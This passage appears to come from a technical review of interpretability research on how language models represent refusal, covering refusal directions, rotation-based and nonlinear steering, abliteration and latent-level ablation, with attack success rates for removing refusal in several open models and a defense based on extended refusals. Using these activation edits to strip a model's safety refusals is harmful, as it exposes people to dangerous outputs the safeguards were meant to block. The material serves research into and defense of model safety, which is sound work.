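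This problem mostly disappears when an activation has many other components. With a third number fixed at 10, the cosine falls from 0.28 to 0.10, roughly in line with the second number. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so cosine is probably an acceptable measure. But requiring the cosines to be exactly equal is slightly odd, because ablating μ shortens the activation, which slightly raises its cosine with an orthogonal λ even if no later layer links the two.

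The paper's main text describes the penalty as acting at the last token, while the appendix describes an average over the tokens of the harmful instruction. An average could hide a large change at the last token. Either way, the search penalises only changes on harmful prompts. Two directions could appear independent on those prompts and still interact on a harmless question about chemistry, just as the positive part in the example is active for only some activations.

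The definition can also make the opposite error, classing two features as dependent when the model reads them separately. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) describes features whose directions are not orthogonal but which linear probes still recover perfectly, because each probe is orthogonal to the other feature's direction.

Suppose one feature has the direction (1, 0) and a second has the direction (1, 1), 45 degrees away. An activation with 2 units of the first and 3 of the second is (5, 3). A probe with weights (1, −1) returns 5 − 3 = 2 for the first feature, and one with weights (0, 1) returns 3 for the second.

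Ablating the first direction gives (0, 3), and the second probe still returns 3. Ablating the second direction gives (1, −1), and the first probe still returns 2. If the model reads the features as these probes do, neither ablation affects how it reads the other feature. But ablating (1, 0) lowers the cosine between the activation and (1, 1) from 0.97 to 0.71, so the two directions fail the test of representational independence.

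The test measures how much of a direction is in the activation, but the model's behaviour depends on how later layers use that activation. To show that the directions work through separate mechanisms, researchers would need to identify the model components that use each direction and check whether they differ.

### The causal inner product

There is also a more basic question about whether the ordinary right angle is the relevant one. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argued that training gives no particular reason to use it. They studied the last step of a language model, which compares a vector λ for the text so far with a vector γ for each word in the vocabulary:

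P(word | text) ∝ exp(λ · γ)

Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, and different vectors can give the same probabilities. If λ = (2, 3) and two words have vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the dot products are 2 and 3. If λ = (2, 1) and the word vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the dot products are again 2 and 3. The predictions are identical, but the angle between the two word vectors is 90 degrees in the first case and 45 degrees in the second.

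Park and colleagues therefore looked for an inner product connected to meaning. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that generalises the dot product. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't undergo both changes. They call an inner product causal if it makes causally separable concepts orthogonal.

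To estimate it, they assumed that a random word's value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for instance, tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to a family of inner products, of which they used the simplest:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, a table of how much they vary along each axis and how the axes vary together. Directions in which all words vary a lot count for less.

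Suppose the word vectors have a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, with no correlation. The formula becomes u₁v₁/4 + u₂v₂.

| Pair of directions | Ordinary cosine | Cosine under the causal inner product |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (2, −1) | 0.6 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | −0.6 |

Two directions 53 degrees apart become orthogonal, and two orthogonal directions end up 127 degrees apart. In Llama 2 7B, most of the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues tested were nearly orthogonal under their causal inner product. To their surprise, the ordinary dot product also worked fairly well in that model. In Gemma 2B, the dot product did not reflect the concepts' meanings, but the causal inner product still did.

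Wollschläger and colleagues cite the work of Park and colleagues as a reason not to assume that directions are causally independent because they are orthogonal under the usual inner product. But that work doesn't provide a better way to measure angles between refusal directions. Park and colleagues say that they do not address the activations of intermediate layers, where researchers usually look for these directions. Their method also needs pairs of single words that differ in one concept, and it's hard to see which pairs would isolate refusal.

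### Objections to the causal inner product

A near-zero value under the causal inner product may also be less informative than it seems. The formula is equivalent to whitening the word vectors (rescaling them until they vary equally and without correlation in all directions) and then taking the ordinary dot product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post criticizing this work and a follow-up paper, argues that whitening makes almost everything nearly orthogonal.

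In its experiments, words for joy were nearly uncorrelated with the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Nonsense categories made of unrelated words gave similar results, and so did word vectors from an untrained model. This is mathematically expected, because whitening could make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal, whatever the words meant, if a vocabulary had no more words than its vectors have dimensions. Real vocabularies are larger, but random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly orthogonal anyway.

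This is a serious objection to using near-orthogonality as evidence of separability, which *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) does for concepts in several languages. A value near zero is informative only if it is clearly closer to zero than the values for made-up concepts.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, treat the dispute as a question about which inner product is used to define orthogonality. Rotating or uniformly stretching the space preserves angles, but some other invertible linear changes of coordinates do not. All of them preserve the dimension of a subspace. A claim that refusal occupies a two-dimensional subspace therefore depends less on the choice of geometry than a claim that two refusal directions are orthogonal.

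Yao and colleagues point to a stronger problem with angles in attention. One can change the query and key vectors, which a model compares to determine where to attend, in ways that alter their angles but not the model's output. These changes leave the residual stream untouched, so they give no reason to reject angles between refusal directions there. Directional ablation also uses the ordinary dot product to determine what to remove, so the ordinary right angle is the correct one for predicting an ablation's immediate effect, even if it has no special significance for the model.

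### Later tests of function

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) derived two directions in Gemma 2 9B, one from harmful requests and the other from questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt is. The directions were about 75 degrees apart. They also did not treat this angle as evidence that the directions were independent, and used ablations to test whether they were.

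They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into many learned features called latents, and ablated the latents that best matched each direction. The effects were selective at a middle layer.

| Latents ablated | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of questions about the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Matched to harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Matched to questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

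At a late layer, ablating the latents for harmful requests also made the model somewhat more compliant with questions about itself. The increase was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 1.35. Each category had only 10 to 20 test prompts.

Khindkar and Povarova consider whether these results reflect two separate refusal circuits or two detectors that feed a shared one. They favour separate circuits because the effects of the two directions emerge at different depths. But two detectors that form at different depths and feed a shared circuit could produce the same pattern, and the leakage at the late layer fits that explanation fairly well. Selective ablation at a middle layer shows that the model detects the two kinds of request separately, but not that it refuses them through separate circuits.

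Steering experiments also suggest that directions at large angles to each other can share later computations in the model. Joad and colleagues found several pairs of refusal directions that were close to orthogonal, but steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing benign ones.

*SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) argues against searching for orthogonal directions. Requiring orthogonality favours directions that are easy to separate, and could miss a concept that varies continuously and appears as many closely related directions. Penalising representational dependence has a similar bias. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, ablating one removes most of the other, so a search with this penalty would tend to reject the pair even if the model used both.

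## Nonlinear structure and steering by rotation, 2025 to 2026

Single directions, subspaces and cones all describe refusal with straight lines. In January 2025, a month before the work on cones, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues argued in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* that refusal is nonlinear and multidimensional. They visualized activations but did not edit them. Later researchers tested edits that follow curves, either rotating an activation or passing it through a learned nonlinear function.

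### Pictures of harmful and harmless prompts

Hildebrandt and colleagues ran six small models on harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless instructions from Alpaca. They recorded the last token's activation throughout each model. To reduce these activations to a few dimensions, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which is linear, and t-SNE and UMAP, which are nonlinear. The nonlinear methods are designed to keep similar activations close together, even if this means bending or stretching the space.

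The team measured how well the two groups separated by rescaling each axis of the picture and subtracting the average distance between groups from the average distance within them. A score of 0 means the groups overlap completely, and −1 means they are very clearly separated. The table gives each model's best score and the layer it came from.

| Model (layers) | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
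| Llama 3.2 1B (16) | −0.45, layer 12 | −0.62, layer 9 | −0.69, layer 16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (28) | −0.51, layer 24 | −0.60, layer 11 | −0.80, layer 15 |
| Qwen2 0.5B (24) | −0.46, layer 1 | −0.73, layer 5 | −0.87, layer 5 |
| Qwen2 1.5B (28) | −0.44, layer 4 | −0.71, layer 2 | −0.89, layer 18 |
| Bloom 560M (24) | −0.41, layer 5 | −0.60, layer 23 | −0.65, layer 22 |
| Bloom 3B (30) | −0.40, layer 6 | −0.63, layer 28 | −0.66, layer 25 |

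Hildebrandt and colleagues conclude that the model families handle refusal differently. In Qwen2, the groups separate within the first few layers. In Bloom, separation peaks around the fifth or sixth layer and then weakens, while in Llama it develops gradually with depth. But these descriptions rest mainly on PCA. With UMAP, the groups separate best near the final layer in both Bloom models, and at layer 18 instead of layer 4 in the larger Qwen2 model.

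In some layers, UMAP also split the harmful prompts into smaller clusters, which the team thinks may correspond to different kinds of harm.

### Why the pictures are weak evidence

The evidence for nonlinearity is that t-SNE and UMAP separated the groups better than PCA in all six models. But the team computed the separation scores from the plots, and a method that pulls neighbours together will raise those scores whatever the shape of the original data.

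Suppose three harmless prompts lie at −3, −2 and −1 on a line and three harmful ones at 1, 2 and 3. A threshold at 0 separates them perfectly, and the score is −0.62. If we tighten the groups to −2.1, −2 and −1.9 and to 1.9, 2 and 2.1, the score improves to −0.97, even though the data are one-dimensional and linearly separable in both cases.

PCA is also a poor test of whether a linear method can separate harmful from harmless prompts, because it finds the directions of greatest variation, which may not be the ones that separate the two groups. A fairer comparison would train linear and nonlinear classifiers on the full activations and test both on new prompts.

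The shapes in the pictures are even less reliable than the scores. According to *Modern Dimension Reduction* (2021), t-SNE and UMAP both use neighbouring points to produce "local versions" of the data. *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware* (2022) adds that t-SNE does not explicitly preserve global structure and depends on random seeds. In *UMAP* (2018), which introduced that method, the two methods find the same groups in several datasets but arrange them differently. A cluster may well be real, but we can learn little about the model from its outline or its distance from other clusters.

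Like the April 2024 plot, these pictures cannot separate harm from refusal. Without interventions, they also do not show that any of this structure affects whether the model refuses.

### Three meanings of "nonlinear"

Calling refusal nonlinear could mean any of three things, none of which implies the others: the activations lie on a curved surface, the boundary between refusing and complying is curved, or an intervention's effect is not proportional to its size.

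The single-direction account can be exactly right even when the data are curved. Suppose each of a model's activations is a pair of numbers, (a, b), and four prompts lie at (5, 0), (4, 3), (0, 5) and (−4, 3), all on a circle of radius 5. If the model refuses whenever a is greater than 2, the boundary is a straight line, and setting a to zero ends all refusals.

Suppose the model refuses whenever a² + b² is greater than 9, so the boundary is a circle. Adding (4, 0) to a harmless prompt at (0, 0) makes the model refuse, but adding the same vector to a harmful prompt at (−4, 0) makes it answer. A direction no longer has a consistent effect, which would be a serious problem for the single-direction account.

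Disproportionate effects are much more common. If the probability of refusal is 1 / (1 + e^(4 − a)), raising a from 0 to 2 adds 10 percentage points, raising it from 4 to 6 adds 38, and raising it from 8 to 10 adds less than 2. Any refusal rate must level off somewhere because it cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Refusal still depends on only one number, and the boundary where it becomes more likely than not is a straight line.

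The January 2025 pictures are evidence only about whether the data are curved. Curvature can still matter for steering, because a straight step may leave the region where activations normally lie. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) argues that linear steering in general treats every region of activation space as equally valid, whereas a path along the surface where activations lie stays close to natural activations. For example, the midpoint of the straight line from (5, 0) to (0, 5) is (2.5, 2.5), which has a length of about 3.5, while rotating from one point to the other keeps the length at 5.

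### Rotating an activation

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, NeurIPS 2025) steers a model by rotating its activations instead of adding a vector to them. Vu and Nguyen preferred rotation for two reasons. Activations grow longer from layer to layer, so adding a vector of fixed length has a different relative effect at each layer. The models they studied also rescale a copy of the activation to a roughly standard length before each attention and MLP step, so the input to each step depends mostly on the activation's direction.

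The method rotates activations within a plane. One axis, b₁, is the refusal direction, a difference in means. The other, b₂, comes from a principal component analysis of the refusal directions found throughout the model, after removing any overlap with b₁. It roughly captures how the refusal direction changes with depth. Both axes have length 1. The part of an activation x that lies in the plane is

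P(x) = (x · b₁)b₁ + (x · b₂)b₂

and the edit turns this part to a target angle θ, measured from the refusal direction:

x′ = x − P(x) + |P(x)| (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

Here |P(x)| is the length of the part of the activation that lies in the plane. The edit doesn't change the part outside the plane, and it keeps the activation's total length the same.

If b₁ is (1, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1), the activation (3, 4) has length 5 and lies 53 degrees from the refusal direction.

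| Edit of (3, 4) | Result | Angle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation to 0° | (5, 0) | 0° | 5 |
| Rotation to 90° | (0, 5) | 90° | 5 |
| Rotation to 180° | (−5, 0) | 180° | 5 |
| Adding (3, 0) | (6, 4) | 34° | 7.2 |
| Subtracting (6, 0) | (−3, 4) | 127° | 5 |
| Directional ablation | (0, 4) | 90° | 4 |

Ablation always leaves the activation at 90 degrees to the refusal direction. Rescaling the result to length 5 gives the same activation as a rotation to 90 degrees. Addition and subtraction can reach any angle between 0 and 180 degrees except the endpoints, because they don't change the perpendicular component of 4. Vu and Nguyen therefore describe both older methods as special cases of rotation if the activation's length is fixed.

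When activations have more than two numbers, the equivalence holds only in the plane that contains both the activation and the refusal direction. That plane is different for every activation, but Angular Steering uses the same plane for all of them. Suppose the activation is (3, 4, 12), with length 13. Rotating it to 180 degrees in the fixed plane gives (−5, 0, 12). Rotating it to 180 degrees in its own plane gives (−13, 0, 0), which has the same length but no component outside the refusal direction.

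Rotation to a target also resembles the affine edit, but the value it sets along the refusal direction, |P(x)| cos θ, varies with the activation, while the affine edit sets the same value for every prompt.

### The adaptive variant

Adaptive Angular Steering rotates an activation only if its component along the refusal direction is positive. If the first coordinate is that component, the method would rotate (3, 4) but leave (−3, 4) unchanged. The aim is to edit activations that lean towards refusal without disturbing the others.

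The rule works best when harmful and harmless prompts lie on opposite sides of zero. Vu and Nguyen found that the two groups did, on average, along the directions they extracted. If harmless prompts averaged 5 along the direction and harmful ones 9, the rule would rotate almost everything.

### Refusal around the circle

Vu and Nguyen tested the adaptive variant on six models: Qwen 2.5 (3B, 7B and 14B), Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used 104 harmful AdvBench requests and moved the target angle around the circle in 10-degree steps.

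In each model, one range of rotation angles produced many refusals and few harmful answers, and a roughly opposite range produced few refusals and many harmful answers. When asked to create a hoax website, for instance, Qwen 2.5 7B refused at 20 degrees, complied reluctantly at 100 and complied directly at 200. At 300 degrees, it criticised the request and offered to help with a site about spotting misinformation. The effect was weakest in Gemma 2 9B. Rotation in a random plane had little or no effect on five of the six models, but it made Qwen 2.5 3B erratic and often incoherent.

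This pattern is what we would expect if refusal depended on a single linear readout. If w is the readout, the score w · x′ changes with the target angle as

constant + |P(x)| |P(w)| cos(θ − φ)

where φ is the readout's own angle in the plane. A cosine has one peak and one trough on opposite sides of the circle, so it would produce one arc of refusal and one of compliance. Curved structure could produce the same two arcs, but nothing in the result requires it.

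The second axis matters, since replacing it with a random direction weakened control in most of the models. This could be because refusal uses two dimensions, or because a single refusal direction, applied throughout the model, fits some layers badly and the second axis corrects for this.

Accuracy on general benchmarks, including school science and mathematical word problems, mostly stayed close to the unedited model's at every angle. The exception was Qwen 2.5 3B, whose accuracy dropped between 160 and 280 degrees. The adaptive rule probably helped, because benchmark questions are harmless and the method may leave many of their activations unedited. Without that rule, both 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text.

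### Is length what matters?

Rotation should outperform addition if refusal is nonlinear in a way that only rotation can exploit. Vu and Nguyen compared the two methods after tuning both, using the activation's own plane. Under the HarmBench classifier, the two methods had identical attack success rates in each of the six models, ranging from 62.5% in Gemma 2 9B to 87.5% in Qwen 2.5 7B. This result does not support a nonlinear account of refusal. Addition did take more work to tune, because it needs a separate strength for each layer.

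Avoiding damage by preserving length also does not fully explain rotation's advantage. Vu and Nguyen compared rotation in the fixed plane with rotation in each activation's own plane, and both preserve length. They used the unedited model to measure the perplexity of the responses. For Gemma 2 9B, the unedited value was 2.2. The highest value at any angle was 2.3 in the fixed plane and 35.1 in the activation's own plane. The example of (3, 4, 12) suggests why. Both rotations give a vector of length 13, but only rotation in the fixed plane keeps the 12.

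*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates three possible explanations: how far a method turns the activation, how precisely it reaches a target for each token, and whether it preserves the activation's length. It also shows that addition is exactly equivalent to Spherical Steering if one tunes the strength of the addition for each token and then restores the activation's original length. Comparing a rotation with ordinary addition at a fixed strength therefore changes at least two things at once.

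Rotation is probably best understood as a convenient way to limit an edit. Its angle is bounded, it can leave most of the activation unchanged, and the adaptive rule leaves many harmless prompts unaffected. Preserving length may help too, but these experiments don't isolate its effect.

### Rotating only some layers

In *Selective Steering* (January 2026), Dang and Ngo restricted rotation to layers where harmful and harmless prompts lie, on average, on opposite sides of zero. They argued that the earlier method fails to preserve vector length, but the formula in both papers does preserve it as long as the two axes are orthogonal and have length 1. For example, at 0 degrees it turns (3, 4) into (5, 0), and both vectors have length 5.

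Selective Steering differs in that it rotates every activation by the same angle instead of to the same angle. A rotation by 90 degrees turns (3, 4) into (−4, 3) and (5, 0) into (0, 5), so the distance between the two activations doesn't change. Rotating both to 90 degrees would turn both into (0, 5).

Dang and Ngo tested the method on 104 AdvBench requests. The table gives attack success rates from the HarmBench classifier.

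| Model | Ablation | Addition | Adaptive rotation | Selective rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55% | 70% | 77% | 80% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 83% | 85% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 74% | 78% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25% | 13% | 39% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 53% | 51% | 70% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56% | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 25% | 0% | 74% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 0% | 67% | 68% |

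Selective rotation has the highest or joint highest rate in every row, though the gains are small in half the models. Each rotation method is scored at its best angle, whereas ablation has only one setting. Dang and Ngo also chose the refusal direction for its similarity to the directions in other layers, not for how well ablating it worked, which may partly explain ablation's low scores.

The zeros for addition reflect tuning more than geometry. In the Gemma models, addition produced degenerate text that contained no refusal phrases. PolyGuard, another classifier, always marked this text as harmful. Vu and Nguyen had reached 62.5% on Gemma 2 9B with tuned addition.

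The clearest gain was in general ability. On 100 mathematical word problems, Gemma 2 2B scored 70% without steering, 8% with adaptive rotation and 69% with selective rotation. Both rotations preserve length, so that can't explain the difference. Selective rotation most likely did better because it leaves many layers unedited.

Other methods have refined the rotation. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) traces the approach to a 2024 method that used a learned probe to choose the rotation. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) introduces an edit that is designed to disturb other features as little as possible and then restores the activation's length. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) moves the activation in several small steps and recalculates the direction after each, so that the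 path can curve. Recalculating should help most if the boundary is curved, because the shortest way across it then depends on the starting point.

### A learned nonlinear edit

Kim (2026) tested curvature more directly in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*. The method passes an activation through an invertible function f, changes one coordinate of the result, and converts it back:

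x′ = f⁻¹(f(x) + αe₁)

where e₁ is (1, 0, 0, …) and α moves the first coordinate to its average on harmless prompts. If f only rotates the axes, this is the affine edit. If f is nonlinear, the edit can move different prompts in different directions.

Suppose a model represents each prompt as a point (a, b) and refuses when a + b² is greater than 3. The harmful prompts are (5, 0), (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the harmless one is (1, 0). The difference between the harmful and harmless means points along a, but an affine edit that sets a to 1 stops the refusal only at (5, 0). If we instead apply f(a, b) = (a + b², b), set the first coordinate to 1 and invert f, we get (1, 0), (−3, 2) and (−3, −2), and the model answers all three. The single number a + b² controls refusal in this model, so refusal can be nonlinear without being multidimensional. Subtracting (4, 0) from each harmful prompt gives the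 same three points, so a linear edit can sometimes work as well even when the boundary is curved.

Kim trained f on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, rewarding edits that moved later activations on harmful prompts towards their usual values on harmless ones. On 313 harmful test prompts, the average StrongREJECT score was 0.813 for the edited Llama 3 8B and 0.760 for the edited Qwen 2.5 7B. Linear edits along the difference in means and along the optimised directions of Wollschläger and colleagues gave comparable scores.

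The nonlinear edit moved activations a much smaller total distance. The table shows the figures for Llama 3 8B, and its last column is the total distance divided by the number of activations edited.

| Method | Activations edited per response | Total distance moved | Distance per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, ablated | 54,778 | 2,898.7 | 0.05 |
| Difference in means, added | 572 | 1,816.2 | 3.2 |
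| Optimised direction, ablated | 59,396 | 1,812.1 | 0.03 |
| Optimised direction, added | 619 | 1,964.5 | 3.2 |
| Nonlinear edit | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Kim takes the smaller total edit size as a sign that the nonlinear edit captures the refusal feature more precisely. But each edit is about as large as in additive steering. The total is smaller because the nonlinear method edits one activation before the response begins, while the linear methods edit every token.

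A small edit may still have large side effects. Kim did not run general benchmarks or measure how the edit changes answers to harmless prompts, so there is no evidence yet that nonlinear edits work better than linear ones when side effects are equal.

The best evidence for curvature is a control in which Kim restricted f to a linear function and trained it the same way. The scores fell to 0.010 for Llama and 0.072 for Qwen, so editing a single linear coordinate once was not enough. The nonlinear function was not flexible enough to succeed in every layer, since it worked well in the middle layers and poorly in early ones.

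However, the nonlinear function can push each prompt in its own direction, while the linear control pushes every prompt along the same line. The gap between them could come from a curved boundary or from several straight directions that matter for different prompts. Editing several linear coordinates at the same place, perhaps using the sets of directions that kernel methods find, could distinguish the two explanations. If that closed most of the gap, a curved account would be mostly unnecessary.

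## What remains after one direction is removed, 2025 to 2026

Ablating one refusal direction seldom makes a model answer every harmful request. In Qwen 3 1.7B, for example, Winninger measured an attack success rate of 80% after ablating the difference-in-means direction. The other 20% of attacks could have failed because part of refusal lies outside that direction, but this isn't the only possible explanation, since at least four different things can survive an ablation.

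| What survives | How it appears |
|---|---|
| Outright refusal | The model still declines the request |
| Hedged or empty answer | The model doesn't decline, but its answer contains nothing harmful |
| Representation of harm | Activations still distinguish harmful from harmless requests, whatever the model answers |
| Dormant features | Features that are normally inactive switch on after the ablation and help to restore refusal |

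An attack success rate counts refusals and empty answers the same way, but only a refusal shows that the model can still refuse. A model may represent harm without this affecting its response, and dormant features could explain why a refusal persists. Instructions can also protect an ablated model, as Llama 2's system prompt did in 2024. Refusals unrelated to safety can survive too, because Joad and colleagues found that different types of refusal share a large component but don't reduce to one direction.

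### Harmfulness and refusal at two token positions

A chat template adds a few tokens after the user's last word to close the user's turn and open the model's. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the template in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The whole request is available at both positions, so both can carry information about it.

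Leaving out the template tokens lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2.

To find out what each position represents, the team needed prompts on which harm and refusal come apart. They collected harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that the models refused. Llama 3, for instance, refused to explain how to "strangle" options, which is a trading strategy. For each activation x, they calculated

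s = cos(x, average for refused harmful requests) − cos(x, average for accepted harmless requests)

A positive score means the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests. At the end of the instruction, accepted harmful requests mostly scored above zero and refused harmless ones below it, so the score tracked whether the request was harmful. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, and the score tracked whether the model refused. In Llama 2, this reversal appeared only in the later layers.

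Arditi and colleagues took their directions from the template tokens and left open whether the directions represented harm or refusal. The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that they represented refusal.

### A test that tells the two directions apart

Zhao and colleagues took a difference in means at each of two token positions to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the best refusal rates were 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

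Because both directions can induce refusal, ordinary steering can't show whether they do different things. The team therefore added a question to each prompt, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so "No" meant that the request was harmless, even though it resembles a refusal. The table shows the main pattern in Qwen2.

| Prompt | Answer without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
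|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Adding it shifts answers to "Certainly" | Adding it mostly leaves "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtracting it shifts answers to "No" | Subtracting it mostly leaves "Certainly" |

Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless prompts tended to produce "Certainly", which suggests that the unchanged answers were not just a result of weak steering. This would be very strange if the direction affected the judgement of harm, because "Certainly" would then mean that reducing refusal made a harmless request look harmful. It makes sense if the direction affects the choice between words of agreement and words of refusal.

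This is good evidence that the two directions have different functions. It doesn't show that they are separate routes to refusal, since the model may compute refusal partly from the harmfulness signal, as Zhao and colleagues suggest.

Harmfulness directions also vary more across categories of risk than refusal directions do. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.60 with the harmfulness directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. Counting the dimensions of harm detection may therefore give a higher number than counting the dimensions of refusal.

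### Harm represented without refusal

Zhao and colleagues built a classifier that flags a prompt if its average harmfulness score across the model's layers is positive. It flagged 94% of the harmful requests accepted by Llama 2, but only 59% of those accepted by Llama 3 and 55% of those accepted by Qwen2. A model can thus represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

Jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes or role-play templates generally lowered the refusal score, while the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the harmfulness score negative as well, so these jailbreaks seem to change how the model represents the request.

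The team also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores barely changed. Zhao and colleagues report similar results for the refusal representation. This counts against their account, because if that representation tracks whether a model refuses, it should have changed when the model stopped refusing.

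None of these measurements were taken after directional ablation. With a cosine of 0.1 between the two directions, ablating the refusal direction would shorten the harmfulness direction by only 0.5% at the layer where the ablation is applied, although later layers could add to the effect.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It studies "abliteration", the popular name for ablation made permanent in a model's weights, and measures the distance between the average activations for harmful and benign prompts at the end of the network. In Qwen2.5 3B, abliteration cut the refusal rate from 93% to 15%, but the distance only from 101 to 67. Some of the remaining distance must come from differences in subject and wording, so it is an upper limit on how much of the representation of harm is left.

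### Latents that switch on after ablation

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for the parts of refusal among sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 861 harmful prompts. For each prompt, they gathered the latents closest to the refusal direction and enlarged the set until ablating it produced a harmful answer. They then discarded groups of latents that had little effect on the probability that the response would start with "I", as in "I cannot".

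This left 110 distinct latents for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma. Ablating them produced harmful answers to 70% of the prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active latents produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma.

They then checked whether the selected latents were active on the prompts, and found that 77 were inactive in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma. Setting an inactive latent to zero should change nothing, yet when they left these latents out, the ablation succeeded on only 372 prompts in Llama (43%) and 103 in Gemma (12%).

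Prakash and colleagues conclude that ablating the active latents causes the inactive ones to switch on and compensate. McGrath and colleagues described this kind of self-repair in 2023 and called it the hydra effect.

The positions where the latents activate complicate this explanation. In Llama, 74% of them activated on system tokens, nearly always on the marker that opens the text. The model has no information about the request at that first position, because attention only brings in earlier tokens, so a latent that activates there cannot be a backup detector of harm.

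It could still make refusal more likely in general. Forcing such latents to high values at the first token made Gemma describe meditation as "potentially harmful", and at still higher values Gemma refused to discuss the subject. In Llama, the same intervention produced only some stray uses of the word "no". The experiment is therefore fairly clear evidence that inactive latents can matter, but much weaker evidence that they form a backup system for recognising harmful requests.

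The number of latents also doesn't measure the number of dimensions, because a sparse autoencoder may split one feature among several latents. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their latents.

A latent can also be active during refusals without causing the behavior it appears to represent. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a latent for apologetic language that was active on 97% of refusals, but strengthening it never made the model open with an apology. A single different latent produced the opening token that carried the tested causal effect. The paper compares refusals with wrong answers, not harmful requests with harmless ones, so it doesn't contradict the results on safety refusal, but it does show that the mechanism behind a refusal isn't always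 redundant.

### How backup hides components from ablation

Suppose a harmful request produces a signal of 6 early in a model. A main component normally copies this signal, so its output a is 6. A backup component supplies a fraction k of whatever the main one leaves out:

b = k(6 − a)

The model refuses when a + b is greater than 4.

| Component ablated | a + b with k = 1 | a + b with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
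| None | 6, refuses | 6, refuses |
| Main | 6, refuses | 3, answers |
| Backup | 6, refuses | 6, refuses |
| Both | 0, answers | 0, answers |

A researcher who ablates one component at a time will conclude that neither matters with the stronger backup, and that only the main component matters with the weaker one. The model has two components in both cases. Measuring activity would also miss the backup, because b is 0 in an ordinary run.

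A weak backup could also explain why a few refusals survive. If a more blatant request produced a signal of 10, ablating the main component would leave b at 5, and the model would still refuse.

A backup component adds to the number of directions one must remove only if it writes along a different direction from the refusal direction. If both components write along the refusal direction, directional ablation at every layer removes both contributions, and removing one direction is still enough. Prakash and colleagues ablated latents, not the direction itself, so their results don't show which is the case.

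### Training on longer refusals

Abu Shairah and colleagues suspected that ablation works because ordinary refusals are short and formulaic, which would concentrate the refusal signal in one direction. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each response gave a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then a short ethical reason. They fine-tuned three chat models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions.

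They then estimated new refusal directions in each fine-tuned model and chose the one whose ablation lowered refusal most while keeping at least 70% of responses coherent. The table shows refusal rates on 550 harmful questions.

| Model | Original | Original, ablated | Extended refusals | Extended refusals, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 20.7% | 100% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% | 90.9% |
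| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% | 96.7% |

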